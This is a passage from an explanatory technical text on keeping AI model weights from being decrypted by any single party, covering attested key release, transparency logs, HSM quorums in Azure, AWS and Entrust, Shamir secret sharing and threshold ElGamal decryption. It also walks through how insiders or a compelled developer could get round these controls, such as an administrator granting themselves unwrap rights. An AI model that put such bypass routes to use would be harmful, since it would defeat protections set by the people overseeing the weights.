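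A similar order to an AI developer would require an image that passes attestation and writes the weights to a disk. If the release policy names the developer's signing key, one signature would be enough, with no change to the policy. If the policy names exact measurements and another organisation edits it, the signed image would not receive the key until that organisation added the new measurement. If the developer can edit the policy, the government could include the edit in the order. A policy that requires both a signature and a listed measurement, as in Microsoft's second example, gives two parties a veto only if different organisations control the signing key and the list of measurements.

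An independent editor also needs a way to judge what it is approving. The measurement of a Nitro enclave image is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters, which doesn't show whether an update is malicious. An editor asked to approve a new string every week, on a short deadline, may soon do so automatically.

### Making changes visible

Reproducible builds let the editor check that a measurement matches the source code. The developer sets up its build process so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical image, byte for byte. The editor, or an auditor working for it, can then read the source, build the image, calculate the measurement and compare it with the one in the request. Making a build reproducible takes work because compilers often insert timestamps or file paths. A server image may also include closed-source drivers that the auditor can't inspect.

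An auditor could miss a vulnerability that the developer deliberately planted in the source, even if the measurement matches. A reproducible build also does not restrict anyone who can change the policy, because the key service will accept an unreproducible image if the policy lists it.

AWS records PutKeyPolicy calls in an account's event history, and an investigator can recover the policy text from each one. The searchable history covers 90 days, so older changes require separately stored logs. For requests from Nitro enclaves, AWS also logs the measurements, so an investigator could spot an unfamiliar image even if the policy named only the signer. These records appear after the fact and belong to the account holder, usually the developer. They help a company investigate its own staff but are of little use to outsiders unless the company shares them.

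A stronger approach grants access only to software whose measurements have been published. The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's own servers. When Apple introduced it in 2024, it promised to publish the measurements of all the software running on these servers in an append-only log, where nobody can alter or remove earlier entries undetected. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements appear in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software images within 90 days of logging them, or sooner if a relevant update became available, so that researchers could examine them.

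To run a spying program on these servers, Apple would therefore have to log the program first. Apple could still run it, and researchers might not get the image for up to 90 days. The device's check also depends on its operating system, which Apple writes and signs, so Apple could in principle remove the check with an update.

The same mechanism could protect weights if the key broker required proof that an image was in a public log. As long as the broker enforced this rule, a secret change would be impossible, but an openly logged one would still work. Public logging also protects weights less than it protects user requests. If researchers discover a bad image on Apple's servers, users can stop sending requests, which protects everything they haven't yet sent. A malicious image needs the weight key only once, and by the time anyone examines the log entry, a readable copy of the weights may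 be on a disk elsewhere. The threat of discovery may deter an executive or a government that wants secrecy, but not one willing to act openly.

Whoever runs a log could also show one version to the broker and another to the public. Independent servers acting as witnesses can prevent this. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2016) proposes that software should reject an authority's statement unless many witnesses have also signed it. The paper's system, CoSi, combines the witnesses' signatures into one short signature that a client can check without contacting anyone.

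The signing scheme uses a setting in which anyone can compute g^x from a number x, but nobody can feasibly recover x from g^x. Each witness i has a secret number x_i and publishes X_i = g^(x_i). The witnesses sign a statement S as follows.

1. Each witness picks a random number v_i and sends V_i = g^(v_i). Multiplying these together gives V.
2. The leader computes a hash c of V and S and sends it to the witnesses.
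3. Each witness that accepts S replies with r_i = v_i − c·x_i. Adding the replies gives r.
4. The signature is the pair (c, r). A client multiplies the witnesses' public values to get X, computes g^r · X^c, and checks that hashing the result with S gives c again.

The check works because the terms containing the secrets cancel, leaving g raised to the sum of the v_i, which is V. The signature lists any offline witnesses, and the client leaves them out of X and decides whether enough remain.

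Syta and colleagues arranged the witnesses in a tree and got more than 8,000 of them to sign a statement in under two seconds. Drijvers and colleagues later showed in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (2019) that an attacker could forge a signature in their signature scheme by opening many signing sessions at once, so a new system should use a repaired scheme.

A broker could require witnesses' signatures on every image before releasing the weight key. A compelled developer could then no longer prepare an image that only the broker sees, because the witnesses would see it too. But in the basic design, a witness confirms little more than that it saw and recorded the statement it signed. It would sign an image that copies the weights unless it was also required to check for that.

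### Requiring someone else's consent

Witnesses can prevent a change, as well as expose it, if they have grounds to refuse to sign. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) gives witnesses checks to perform on software updates. A developer submits the source code and the compiled program with signatures from a required number of its team. The witnesses verify those signatures, and some of them rebuild the program to confirm that it matches the source. They collectively sign the update and add it to a public release log only if these checks pass. On Debian Linux packages with reproducible builds, the process took about five minutes per package on average. A full inference image would probably take longer, but a delay of even a few hours would matter little for a routine update.

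CHAINIAC protects users against a stolen signing key or a tampered build server. A developer acting under orders is harder to guard against, because its management can tell the whole team to sign, and the program will match its source code. The source code could openly include an instruction to copy out the weights, and witnesses that checked only signatures and builds would approve it. To prevent this, the witnesses would need to review what the source code does and have the authority to reject it. They would then have the workload of custodians and be exposed to the same pressure.

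Another option is to have several parties vote on changes to the policy. dstack, an open-source system for running containers in TEEs, shows how this can work without a trusted administrator. Its key service runs inside a TEE and derives each application's keys from a root key. Before supplying a key, it checks a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain, which lists the approved hashes of the application's configuration. A new version with an approved hash receives the same keys as the old one, so whoever can add a hash can obtain the keys.

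The contract's owner can change the release rule. If the owner is a single account held by the developer, dstack makes changes public but doesn't prevent them. The owner can instead be an account that requires approval from several people, such as four out of seven. If the developer controls fewer than four of those votes, it can't add a malicious image alone, and neither can a government that can compel only the developer. Routine fixes need the same approval, so the voters can also block an update that the developer urgently needs.

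A time delay takes less work to run, because nobody has to approve routine updates. The contract publishes a proposed hash but activates it only after, say, seven days. Outsiders can use those days to rebuild the image and read its source. The delay prevents a malicious change only if someone other than the developer can cancel the change or disable the key before the period ends. Otherwise, outsiders may detect the change but cannot stop it. The delay also leaves a known vulnerability open for a week each time the developer needs an urgent fix. A designer could let a vote shorten the delay in an emergency, but then the voters could also approve a malicious image quickly.

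dstack also has to decide which versions of the key service itself to trust. A new copy of the service receives the root key from an existing copy after attestation, and a separate contract lists the approved measurements. Whoever controls that second contract could approve a version of the key service that reveals the root key, and with it the keys of every application. A vote or delay on the application's contract gives no protection against this unless the key service's contract has equally strict rules.

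## HSM quorums

An HSM can also enforce a quorum itself, carrying out certain actions only when at least M of N named people approve. Each person usually holds a smart card or hardware token, as in the similar arrangement that protects the root key of the domain name system. Some HSMs enforce the threshold by splitting a secret among the cards, so that fewer than M cards cannot reconstruct it. Others require each person to sign the command and then count the valid signatures, so the threshold depends on the HSM's firmware counting correctly.

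The protection a quorum gives depends on which actions require its approval. Someone who can restore an HSM can build a second one with the same keys, and someone who can administer it controls permissions. Someone who can use a wrapping key can send the HSM a wrapped weight key and get it back in plaintext, without being able to restore or administer the HSM. Even if a developer required ten people to approve a restoration, a single service account with permission to unwrap could still get the weight key in one call.

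### Azure Managed HSM

Azure Managed HSM gives each customer a dedicated group of three HSM partitions on separate servers. The customer controls a file called the security domain, which contains everything needed to rebuild the group, including its credentials and the key that protects its backups. Before the HSM will create any keys, the customer must generate between three and ten RSA key pairs, send Azure the public keys, choose a threshold and download the file. According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, the service encrypts the security domain under a fresh symmetric key, splits that key using Shamir's scheme (explained in the next section), and encrypts the shares to the customer's public keys.

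Microsoft describes how a customer uses the file to copy an HSM:

1. The customer creates a new HSM and puts it in recovery mode. The new HSM generates a key pair and returns the public half.
2. The holders supply enough private keys to decrypt the old security domain on their own computer, which can be offline. The software re-encrypts the file to the new HSM's public key.
3. The customer uploads the result, and both HSMs then have the same security domain.
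4. The customer restores a full backup of the old HSM, which brings over its keys and role assignments.

The second step gathers the private keys and the decrypted security domain on one computer. Whoever controls that computer could keep a copy, and would then need only a backup file to attempt another restoration without the holders. Holders who don't trust each other would have to inspect the machine beforehand and wipe or destroy it afterwards.

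If one or two of the three partitions fail, Azure replaces them automatically. The holders are needed only if all three are lost, or if the customer has deleted the HSM and wants to restore it.

Microsoft gives a sample quorum of four key pairs, any two of which can rebuild the security domain. They are held by a business unit's technical lead, a security architect, a security engineer and an application developer. All four work for the customer, as Microsoft recommends, because the quorum is meant to protect the company if one employee resigns or turns malicious. Since the service receives only public keys, a developer could presumably include keys held by outside organisations. Those organisations would have a say in copying the HSM but not in its daily use.

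Account roles control daily use. The table shows which powers the quorum covers.

| Power | Who has it | Does it need the quorum? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the HSM elsewhere | Anyone with the security domain, enough of its private keys and a backup | Yes |
| Administer the HSM | Anyone with the Managed HSM Administrator role | No |
| Unwrap a weight key | Any account whose role permits unwrapping, such as a Crypto User | No |

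According to Microsoft's *Local RBAC built-in roles for Managed HSM*, administrators cannot use keys but can assign roles, so an administrator can become a Crypto User, much as in an ordinary Azure vault. The customer's Global Administrators, who manage its Microsoft accounts, can appoint HSM administrators even if they have no role on the HSM. One Global Administrator with the encrypted files could therefore become an HSM administrator, take the Crypto User role, and decrypt the weights. Microsoft offers a tool that requires administrators to get approval before a powerful role takes effect, but the customer runs that tool and can change its settings.

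One administrator may also be able to replace the quorum. According to the documentation for Azure's Chinese cloud, an administrator can download the security domain again under a new set of keys, so that a company can recover if the old keys are lost or stolen. A dishonest administrator could generate three key pairs, keep all of them, and download the security domain under those keys. The same role permits a full backup, so an administrator who could also create a new HSM would have everything needed to copy the old one. Granting themselves permission to unwrap would be quicker, but a copy could remain after they lost the role and the original was deleted.

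Microsoft recommends alerts on these downloads. An earlier global edition of Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* doesn't mention the option and tells customers with a compromised security domain to decrypt their data and move to a new HSM. A developer that plans to rely on outside holders should test whether its HSM allows the new download.

Microsoft says that none of its staff can reach customers' keys, even with physical access to the servers. The software that controls each partition runs in an Intel TEE, and the credentials are random values that no person sees. When Azure replaces a failed instance, the remaining instances share their secrets with the replacement after checking that it runs code signed with the Managed HSM team's key. If Microsoft, which holds that key, signed a malicious version and deployed it as a replacement, the remaining instances might accept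 it, and the customer's quorum would not be involved. Microsoft would still need the encrypted files, but a developer may well store those in Azure too.

### Amazon's operators

AWS KMS also has a quorum, but customers are not part of it. Its members are Amazon employees called operators, each with a hardware token that holds a signing key. According to AWS's *Internal communication security*, one operator signs a command, others add their signatures, and the HSM checks each signature against its list of operators and then checks that the group satisfies the rule for that command.

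According to AWS's *Domains and domain state*, a quorum of operators can add or remove operators and HSMs and replace the domain keys, which a region's HSMs share and use to encrypt customers' keys. It can also change the quorum rules, so enough operators could vote to lower the number of votes required.

Customers' requests need no operator signatures. A server at the edge of the service passes each request to an HSM over an authenticated session, and the HSM unwraps the weight key if the customer's key policy permits the request. The quorum thus stops a lone Amazon employee from tampering with the HSMs, while the customer's policy determines who can decrypt.

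The HSMs encrypt the domain keys to every machine on the membership list. Requiring a quorum to change that list prevents a single operator from registering an ordinary computer as an HSM and receiving the domain keys on it. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2019), in *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service*, proved that the protocol keeps the domain keys secret from an attacker who can interfere with messages and add or remove machines. At worst, the attacker can make the service stop responding. Three of the ten researchers worked at AWS, but a proof assistant checked every step.

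They bound the attacker's chance of success by

2 · ((q_ops + q_hid) · ε_sig + q_dom · ε_aead + ε_cr + ε_mrpke + ε_coll)

q_ops, q_hid and q_dom are the maximum numbers of operators, HSMs and domain keys. Each ε is the tiny probability of one of these events: forging a signature, breaking one of two kinds of encryption, breaking the hash function, or two signature keys coinciding. The formula has no term for operators who conspire, because the theorem assumes that at least one of any n operators follows the protocol, where n is the required number of approvals. If n is two, two dishonest operators are enough to break the system.

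That assumption is reasonable if the threat is a few corrupt employees, but weak if it is the company itself. If AWS's management or a court ordered enough operators to certify a false HSM, they might all comply, and the proof would no longer apply. AWS also requires several people for firmware updates and has an independent group review the updates, but that group is inside AWS.

### A quorum on using the key

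Some HSMs can require a quorum to approve the use of a key. Entrust's nShield HSMs use two kinds of smart card for quorums. According to Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.3 Management Guide* (2025), an administrator card set authorises configuration, recovery and replacement, and the number of cards required can vary by action. Optional operator card sets control the use of particular keys. Each operator card stores a fragment of the key that protects those keys, so fewer cards than the quorum reveal nothing useful.

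With an ordinary operator card set, the last card presented must stay in the reader. If someone removes it, the HSM erases the key from memory. A set of N cards with a threshold of K can therefore serve at most N − K + 1 machines at once. With a three-of-five set, the first HSM retains one card, leaving four, and the second retains another, leaving three. After the third HSM, only two cards remain, so nobody can load the key onto a fourth.

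"Persistent" cards remove that limit by leaving the key loaded after the holders remove their cards. According to Entrust's *Security Worlds*, the key stays loaded until a preset time runs out, the application disconnects or the HSM loses power. Until then, the application can use the key without further approval. For a model, the application would probably be the key broker, so the cardholders would control when the broker could start work but not which servers received the weight key afterwards.

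Voting on every release is possible but laborious. If a developer ran 1,000 servers and restarted each once a week, the holders would have to approve about 143 releases a day, or one every ten minutes around the clock. A crash that took down the whole fleet would produce 1,000 requests at once. At that rate, holders would soon approve requests without checking them. For this reason, Microsoft considers smart-card quorums generally impractical for HSMs that cloud services call continuously, and Entrust offers keys that need no cards, for use on servers that must recover immediately after a reset.

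Administrators can also use their cards to bypass the quorum of operator cards. Entrust lets a customer decide during setup whether administrators can replace a set of operator cards. If replacement is allowed, administrators can issue themselves a new set and use the keys the old set protected. Without it, losing too many operator cards makes those keys unusable.

### Losing the quorum

A threshold meant to prevent theft can also lock out the owner if too many key holders or cards become unavailable. Microsoft cannot recover a customer's security domain, so if an Azure HSM is gone and too few key holders remain, the customer loses every key in it and all the data those keys encrypted. If the HSM is still running, the customer can use it to decrypt the data and start again, or download the security domain under new keys where Azure allows this. nShield customers who can no longer use their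 administrator card set must replace the whole system and generate new keys. Entrust therefore advises against requiring every card, since a single faulty card would then force this replacement.

The threshold affects the risk considerably. Suppose each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of losing their key before anyone notices.

| Rule | Chance that too few keys remain | Could two separate groups each meet the threshold? |
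|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0.05% | Yes |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | No |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | No |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | No |

Entrust recommends keeping the total N below twice the quorum K, as in three of five or five of nine, so that whoever has a quorum knows nobody else does. Microsoft's sample quorum of two out of four breaks this rule, because one pair could rebuild the security domain without the other pair knowing. It is also below Microsoft's own recommended quorum of at least three.

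The 5 percent figure is invented, and real losses are rarely independent. A merger, bankruptcy or round of layoffs can remove several holders in the same month. Microsoft recommends reviewing the quorum at least every quarter and whenever a holder leaves. For most data, a company can reduce the danger by keeping a second copy elsewhere. A developer that wants its weights to be inaccessible can't keep a readable copy, so if it loses the quorum, it may have to pay to train the model again.

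### Keys held outside the cloud

A customer can also keep the wrapping key in its own hardware and have the cloud service call that hardware whenever it needs the key. Microsoft's version, external key management, entered public preview in 2026. Managed HSM forwards each request to a proxy, a program that translates it for the customer's HSM, and returns the result to the application. Microsoft says that the external key never enters its infrastructure and that the customer can halt all operations at any time by disconnecting the hardware. Amazon has offered a similar service, External Key Store, since 2022, and Google has one called Cloud External Key Manager.

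This control makes availability depend on the owner. Microsoft's service guarantee ends where Azure calls the proxy. If the owner's HSM or network fails, Azure cannot decrypt the data until the owner repairs it, and if the owner loses the key, the data cannot be recovered. Microsoft advises customers to use the feature only when a law or contract requires it. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that advice, since the alternative is its own HSMs, but the feature does create extra work for customers. The preview is designed for data at rest in Azure services and supports only some key operations, so a developer couldn't assume that it works with attested release.

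An HSM outage would be less disruptive for a model than for a database, because servers that had already loaded the weights could keep running until they restarted. For the same reason, disconnecting the HSM blocks only new releases of the weight key.

If the developer owns the external HSM, the arrangement takes power away from the cloud company but still lets the developer decrypt on demand. Microsoft also allows a trusted third party to run the HSM. In the general design Microsoft describes, the external HSM returns the weight key in plaintext over an encrypted connection. The third party could therefore keep a copy of the weight key, and would then need only the encrypted files to read the weights.

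Amazon's design avoids this by encrypting twice. KMS first encrypts the weight key under its own key, and the external HSM then encrypts the result. Neither AWS nor the custodian can undo both layers alone, and the developer cannot undo them if the custodian refuses. If nobody has kept another copy of the weight key, no single party can decrypt on demand. Few commercial services come this close to passing the single-party test.

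The custodian still has trouble telling a good request from a bad one, because each request comes from the cloud's key service and the external system must rely on what that service reports about the caller. Google can attach a reason to each request, including a code for access in response to a legal demand. The key's owner can refuse on that basis, but this depends on Google supplying the correct code. A developer under an order of its own could also send a request that looked like an ordinary server start, and a custodian that approved server starts automatically would let it through.

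### Operators that gave up their own access

Apple has gone further than sharing control of the HSMs that protect iCloud Keychain backups. According to its platform security guide, it has destroyed the administrative cards that would let anyone change the HSMs' firmware. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told the Black Hat conference in 2016 that the company had put the cards through a blender. Under the firmware's rules, also described in the guide, a cluster of HSMs releases a user's encrypted password backup only to someone who knows the user's security code, and destroys the record after ten attempts. Any attempt to alter the firmware or reach the private key makes the cluster delete that key.

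Apple thus gave up the power to change the firmware in existing clusters, whether to raise the attempt limit, fix a bug or obey an order to unlock a record. It kept power over future backups, because it can build new clusters with different rules and it writes the software on users' devices that decides which cluster to use.

WhatsApp introduced a comparable system for chat backups in 2021. The phone encrypts the backup with a random key, which the user can store under a password in a vault of HSMs spread across several data centres. After a limited number of wrong passwords, the vault makes the key permanently inaccessible. WhatsApp says it knows that a key exists but not what it is, so it cannot reset a forgotten password. A formal analysis of the protocol by Davies and colleagues (2023) largely confirmed its security but found that a corrupted server could, under certain conditions, make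 more password guesses than earlier analysis had suggested.

Unlike Apple, WhatsApp did not claim in its announcement that the administrator cards had been destroyed. Its promise therefore depends partly on who can install new code on the HSMs, and on the phone app, which WhatsApp also writes.

Constant reloading would not prevent Apple's approach from working for weights, because unwrapping a 32-byte key takes little compute and Apple's clusters answer requests all day without their administrators. Constant change would be harder to handle, because the permanent firmware would have to contain the rule for releasing the weight key, including the checks on attestations. Updates would be as difficult as under a locked release policy, and a rule written for today's chips might not be able to process attestations from the next generation.

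A designer could make the firmware permanent but have it accept new measurements that independent custodians approve by vote, as a dstack contract can. Nobody could then lower the threshold, whereas the operators of AWS KMS can vote to change theirs. But any bug in the vote-counting code would also be permanent.

Hardware failure would also be more serious for a model developer. If Apple's cluster deletes its key, users still have their passwords on their devices and can enrol again, and a WhatsApp user's phone still has its chats. A developer that had truly locked itself out would have no such copy of the weights. It would need to load the wrapping key onto enough HSMs, in enough places, before destroying the cards, because it might be impossible to add replacements afterwards, and each failure would then bring the model closer to permanent loss.

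Outsiders also have only Apple's statement that every card was destroyed. Custodians who relied on the same step to protect model weights would need to be present when the HSM issued the cards, count them, and watch the developer destroy each one.

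## Splitting a key so that no one holds it

An HSM quorum leaves a complete wrapping key inside a device, so the key's security still depends on the people who build, certify and update that device. A developer can avoid this by splitting the key. Each custodian holds a share, a large number that is useless alone, and any M of the N custodians can use the key together. Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), and Azure's Managed HSM uses it to protect a customer's security domain.

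### Shamir's method

Two points fix a straight line, but any number of lines pass through a single point. To require two custodians, a dealer (the party that creates the shares) picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each custodian one point on it. To require three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, the dealer picks M − 1 random numbers a_1, a_2 and so on, and computes

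f(x) = s + a_1·x + a_2·x² + … + a_(M−1)·x^(M−1) (mod p)

Here s is the secret, p is a prime larger than any possible secret, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Custodian i receives f(i). For a 256-bit key, p is slightly above 2^256, so each share is about as long as the key.

Suppose p = 17, the secret is 5, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, here 3, so f(x) = 5 + 3x and the shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. If custodians 1 and 3 combine their shares, they can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from custodian 1's share of 8 gives the secret, 5.

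The general method is to multiply each share by a coefficient and add the results. For custodians 1 and 3, the coefficients are 3/(3 − 1) and 1/(1 − 3). Dividing by 2 modulo 17 means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. The coefficients are therefore 10 and 8, and 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 5. Anyone can calculate the coefficients, because they depend only on which custodians take part and not on anyone's share.

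On its own, custodian 1 knows only that f(1) = 8. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 16, the slope would be 9, because 16 + 9 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help custodian 1, because the share contains no information about the secret. The dealer must allow a slope of zero, since otherwise custodian 1 could rule out 8 as the secret.

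This guarantee covers the shares only while they are apart. Plain sharing still gives one party the whole key at two moments, when the dealer creates it and when a machine reassembles it. *Threshold Cryptography I*, a guide from the blockchain security company CertiK, notes that a trusted dealer is a risk even if the key is later deleted. The other custodians can't confirm that no copy survives. Whoever collects the shares can also keep the reassembled key. If custodian 1 sends its share, 8, to custodian 3, custodian 3 learns the secret and never needs custodian 1 again. A model's servers restart often, so a scheme that reassembled the wrapping key at each start would run this risk every time.

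### Creating a key without a dealer

Distributed key generation removes the need for a single dealer by having every custodian deal shares of its own random secret. Torben Pedersen described the best-known version in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (1991). Each custodian picks a random line and gives every custodian, including itself, one point on it. Each then adds up the points it has received, and the total is its share of a key that nobody chose.

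The same small numbers show how this works. Each row lists one custodian's secret line and the points it hands out, modulo 17.

| | To custodian 1 | To custodian 2 | To custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 picks 9 + 4x | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Custodian 2 picks 1 + 15x | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Custodian 3 picks 12 + x | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Total, kept as the share | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The three lines add up to 5 + 3x, so the custodians hold the same shares as before, but none of them has seen the 5. Custodian 1 knows only that its own 9 went into the sum, and the other two contributions could have brought the total to any value.

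A dishonest custodian could send points that do not lie on one line, so different pairs of points would later recover different keys. Paul Feldman's *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1987) prevents this with the one-way arithmetic behind CoSi's signatures, in which g^x does not reveal x. Each custodian publishes g raised to each number in its formula, so for the line s + a·x it publishes A = g^s and B = g^a. The recipient of point number i checks that g^(point) = A · B^i. CertiK describes Pedersen's method as custodians running Feldman's in parallel. Multiplying everyone's published g^s values gives g^(the joint secret), which serves as a public key.

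Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin showed in 1999 that a cheater in Pedersen's version can wait for the other contributions and then decide whether to get itself disqualified, which slightly skews the resulting public key. The cheater still doesn't learn the private key. Their repaired version hides the contributions until it is too late to back out.

### Using a key without assembling it

The custodians can also use the joint key without assembling it. Each custodian applies its own share and sends back a partial result, and combining these results completes the operation. The ElGamal encryption scheme suits this well. Its wrapping key has a public half, which anyone can use to wrap a weight key, and a private half, which unwraps it, so only the private half needs splitting.

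Let x be the private key and Y = g^x the public key. To wrap a weight key, a program picks a random number k and computes the mask Y^k. It hashes the mask into a one-time key, uses that key to encrypt the weight key, stores the ciphertext with C = g^k, and deletes k. Because Y^k = C^x, anyone who can raise C to the power x can recover the mask.

1. The machine that needs the weight key sends C to the custodians.
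2. Custodian i raises C to the power of its share, s_i, and returns the partial result D_i = C^(s_i).
3. The machine raises each of the M partial results to that custodian's coefficient and multiplies them together. The exponents add up just as the shares would, so the product is C^x, the mask.
4. The machine hashes the mask and decrypts the weight key.

With g = 8 and multiplication modulo 103, the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents follow the arithmetic of the earlier example. With x = 5, the public half is 8^5 = 14. If the wrapping program picked k = 6, then C = 8^6 = 9 and the mask was 14^6 = 30. Custodian 1 returns 9^8 = 34 and custodian 3 returns 9^14 = 13. The machine computes 34^10 × 13^8 = 30, which gives it the mask without it ever having x or either share. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could work back to a share from a partial result.

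The machine can therefore unwrap only this weight key. If the custodians had sent their shares, it could have combined them and unwrapped every weight key the developer had ever wrapped under Y, for as long as it kept the result. Custodians usually attach a short proof that they used their real share, because one wrong reply would make the product wrong.

Custodians also need to know which weight key they are unwrapping. Plain ElGamal lets a requester disguise C by multiplying it by g^r for some number r, then remove the effect of r from the answer. A custodian could therefore unwrap the newest model's key while believing it was the key to an old, harmless one. Shoup and Gennaro, in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (1998), solved this by adding a proof and a label to each wrapped message. Custodians check both before they reply, and the label could name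 the model.

Threshold decryption protects only the wrapping key. The program that encrypts the weight files needs the weight key, so if it runs on the developer's ordinary computers, the developer can keep a copy. For the developer to fail the single-party test, that program would also have to run inside a TEE, generate the weight key there and erase it after encrypting the files.

### Replacing shares, and the state of the standards

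A thief who steals one share this year and another next year could eventually reach the threshold. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung, 1995) proposed a defence in which the custodians periodically generate a random line through zero together and add its points to their shares. In the small example, adding 6x turns the shares 8, 11 and 14 into 14, 6 and 15. The secret is still 5, because the new line is 5 + 9x. A thief with custodian 1's old share and custodian 3's new one would calculate 13 instead of 5.

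Later protocols let custodians leave and join during such a refresh. These refreshes work only if custodians erase their old shares. If M former custodians kept theirs, they could still combine them to reconstruct the current wrapping key. Shutting them out would require a new wrapping key and a new weight key for the files, since the old wrapping key would still decrypt any old copy of the wrapped weight key.

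NIST, the agency that standardises cryptography for US federal use, has not yet standardised any of this. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), published in final form in January 2026, covers operations that NIST has already standardised as well as newer ones. NIST (2025) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties perform a cryptographic operation together while its private key is, or becomes, secret-shared among them.

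Teams had to submit short previews before they could submit full packages with specifications and code. NIST reports receiving 60 previews over three rounds. About two-thirds cover signatures, and only seven list public-key encryption, the category that includes threshold decryption of a wrapped key. Several teams also propose distributed key generation. As of 20 November 2026, NIST had not set deadlines for the full packages. After the packages arrive, Brandão and Peralta expect a period of public analysis and a report that characterises the techniques and may recommend further steps.

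Threshold ElGamal is also vulnerable to a large enough quantum computer, which could calculate x from the public Y without any custodian's help. Someone could copy the encrypted files and the wrapped weight key today and decrypt them once such a machine existed. Several of the encryption write-ups, including those for the lattice-based schemes Amber and Adamas, use mathematics that researchers expect to resist quantum computers, but none has been through the public analysis that NIST plans.

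### Attesting to each custodian separately

In ordinary attested release, a single broker checks the evidence and hands over the weight key. Threshold decryption can divide both jobs among the custodians. They first generate the wrapping key together and publish its public half, Y. An attested program creates the weight key, encrypts the files and wraps the weight key under Y. Each time a server starts, the exchange runs as follows.

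1. The server boots the approved software in a TEE. The software generates a fresh key pair and asks each custodian for a nonce.
2. For each custodian, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of that custodian's nonce and the TEE's public key. The server sends the custodian this report and the wrapped weight key.
3. Each custodian verifies the report with its own software, compares the measurement with its own list of approved images, and reads the label to see which model the request concerns.
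4. If satisfied, the custodian computes its partial result, attaches the proof, and encrypts both to the TEE's public key.
5. The TEE decrypts the replies and discards any with a faulty proof. Once it has M good ones, it combines them, unwraps the weight key and decrypts the weights.

Step 3 would be much weaker if the custodians shared a verifier. If five custodians all accepted a signed token from one attestation service, as Azure's Key Vault does, whoever ran that service could issue a false token and collect all five partial results. The threshold would not protect against this. If the custodians check the hardware evidence themselves, an attacker has to deceive M of them or forge the hardware's signature.

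Without the encryption in step 4, a server operator could collect M partial results in transit, compute the mask, and unwrap the weight key outside the TEE.

When each custodian keeps its own list of accepted measurements, no one person or company can change the release rule. In a three-of-five scheme, a new version of the inference software can run once three custodians have added its measurement. Retiring a faulty version that all five accept also takes three, because it can still get the weight key while three custodians accept it. In a two-of-five scheme, two custodians could admit a malicious image, but retiring a dangerous one that all five accept would take four. In general, an M-of-N scheme needs N − M + 1 custodians to retire an image they all accept.

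This arrangement handles frequent server restarts better than smart cards do, because computers answer the requests and each answer takes only a few signature checks and exponentiations. People would need to act only when the list of images changed. However, M custodians must have a machine online at all times, and each share is stored on a networked computer instead of on a card in a safe. A custodian could keep its share in its own HSM or TEE.

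The scheme does well on the single-party test. The developer may have the encrypted files and the wrapped weight key, but it needs M custodians to decrypt them. A custodian that stole the files would need M − 1 others. However, the developer could regain control if it wrote the custodians' software and could update it automatically, because one update could send it every share. The threshold also wouldn't constrain the developer if it controlled M of the custodians through ownership or contracts, so the scheme depends on who the custodians are.

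### Two systems that split keys

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of the same name that combines key sharing with attestation in much the same order. The key shares protect users' prompts and answers, not the model weights. Anyone can dispute an answer, and independent verifiers then rerun the model to check whether they get the same bytes. The platform encrypts each request and answer under a public key, and a group of key servers, which the paper calls shards, holds the private key in shares.

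When a dispute arises, each verifier boots the approved software in a TEE. Each shard independently checks that the TEE's attestation is valid and fresh, then sends its share over a mutually attested, encrypted connection. The TEE reassembles the private key in memory, decrypts the disputed request, reruns the model and wipes the key.

Alves and colleagues divide the checking among the shards but not the use of the key. The shards send their whole shares instead of partial results, so the complete private key exists in the TEE for a while. A committee of verifiers handles each full dispute, so the complete key appears in every member's TEE. A flaw in any one of these TEEs could leak the key, which decrypts every request and answer encrypted under it.

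EigenAI limits the damage by changing the key periodically. Each receipt records the period in which the platform encrypted the data, and the shards will not help reassemble a retired key. This prevents a verifier from obtaining a key after it has been retired, but it doesn't stop a thief who already has the key. A developer that copied this design for weights could avoid the problem by having the shards return partial results instead of reassembling the key, which would take little extra computation.

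Alves and colleagues suggest splitting the private key with Shamir's scheme but do not specify who generates it beforehand. They tested how fast their software runs and whether it reproduces answers exactly, and all 10,000 runs matched on the same type of GPU. They report no tests of the key service, so EigenAI is useful mainly as a design.

Google Cloud's *Split-trust Encryption Tool* is simpler and has existed for some years. It encrypts data under a fresh key, splits that key, and has two key management services each protect one part. Google runs one service, and the other is run outside Google. According to Google Cloud, the two operators could read the data only by colluding and also obtaining the encrypted files. Either service can also require an attestation before it takes part, and the tool works with Google's Confidential Space, which runs attested workloads in confidential virtual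 machines.

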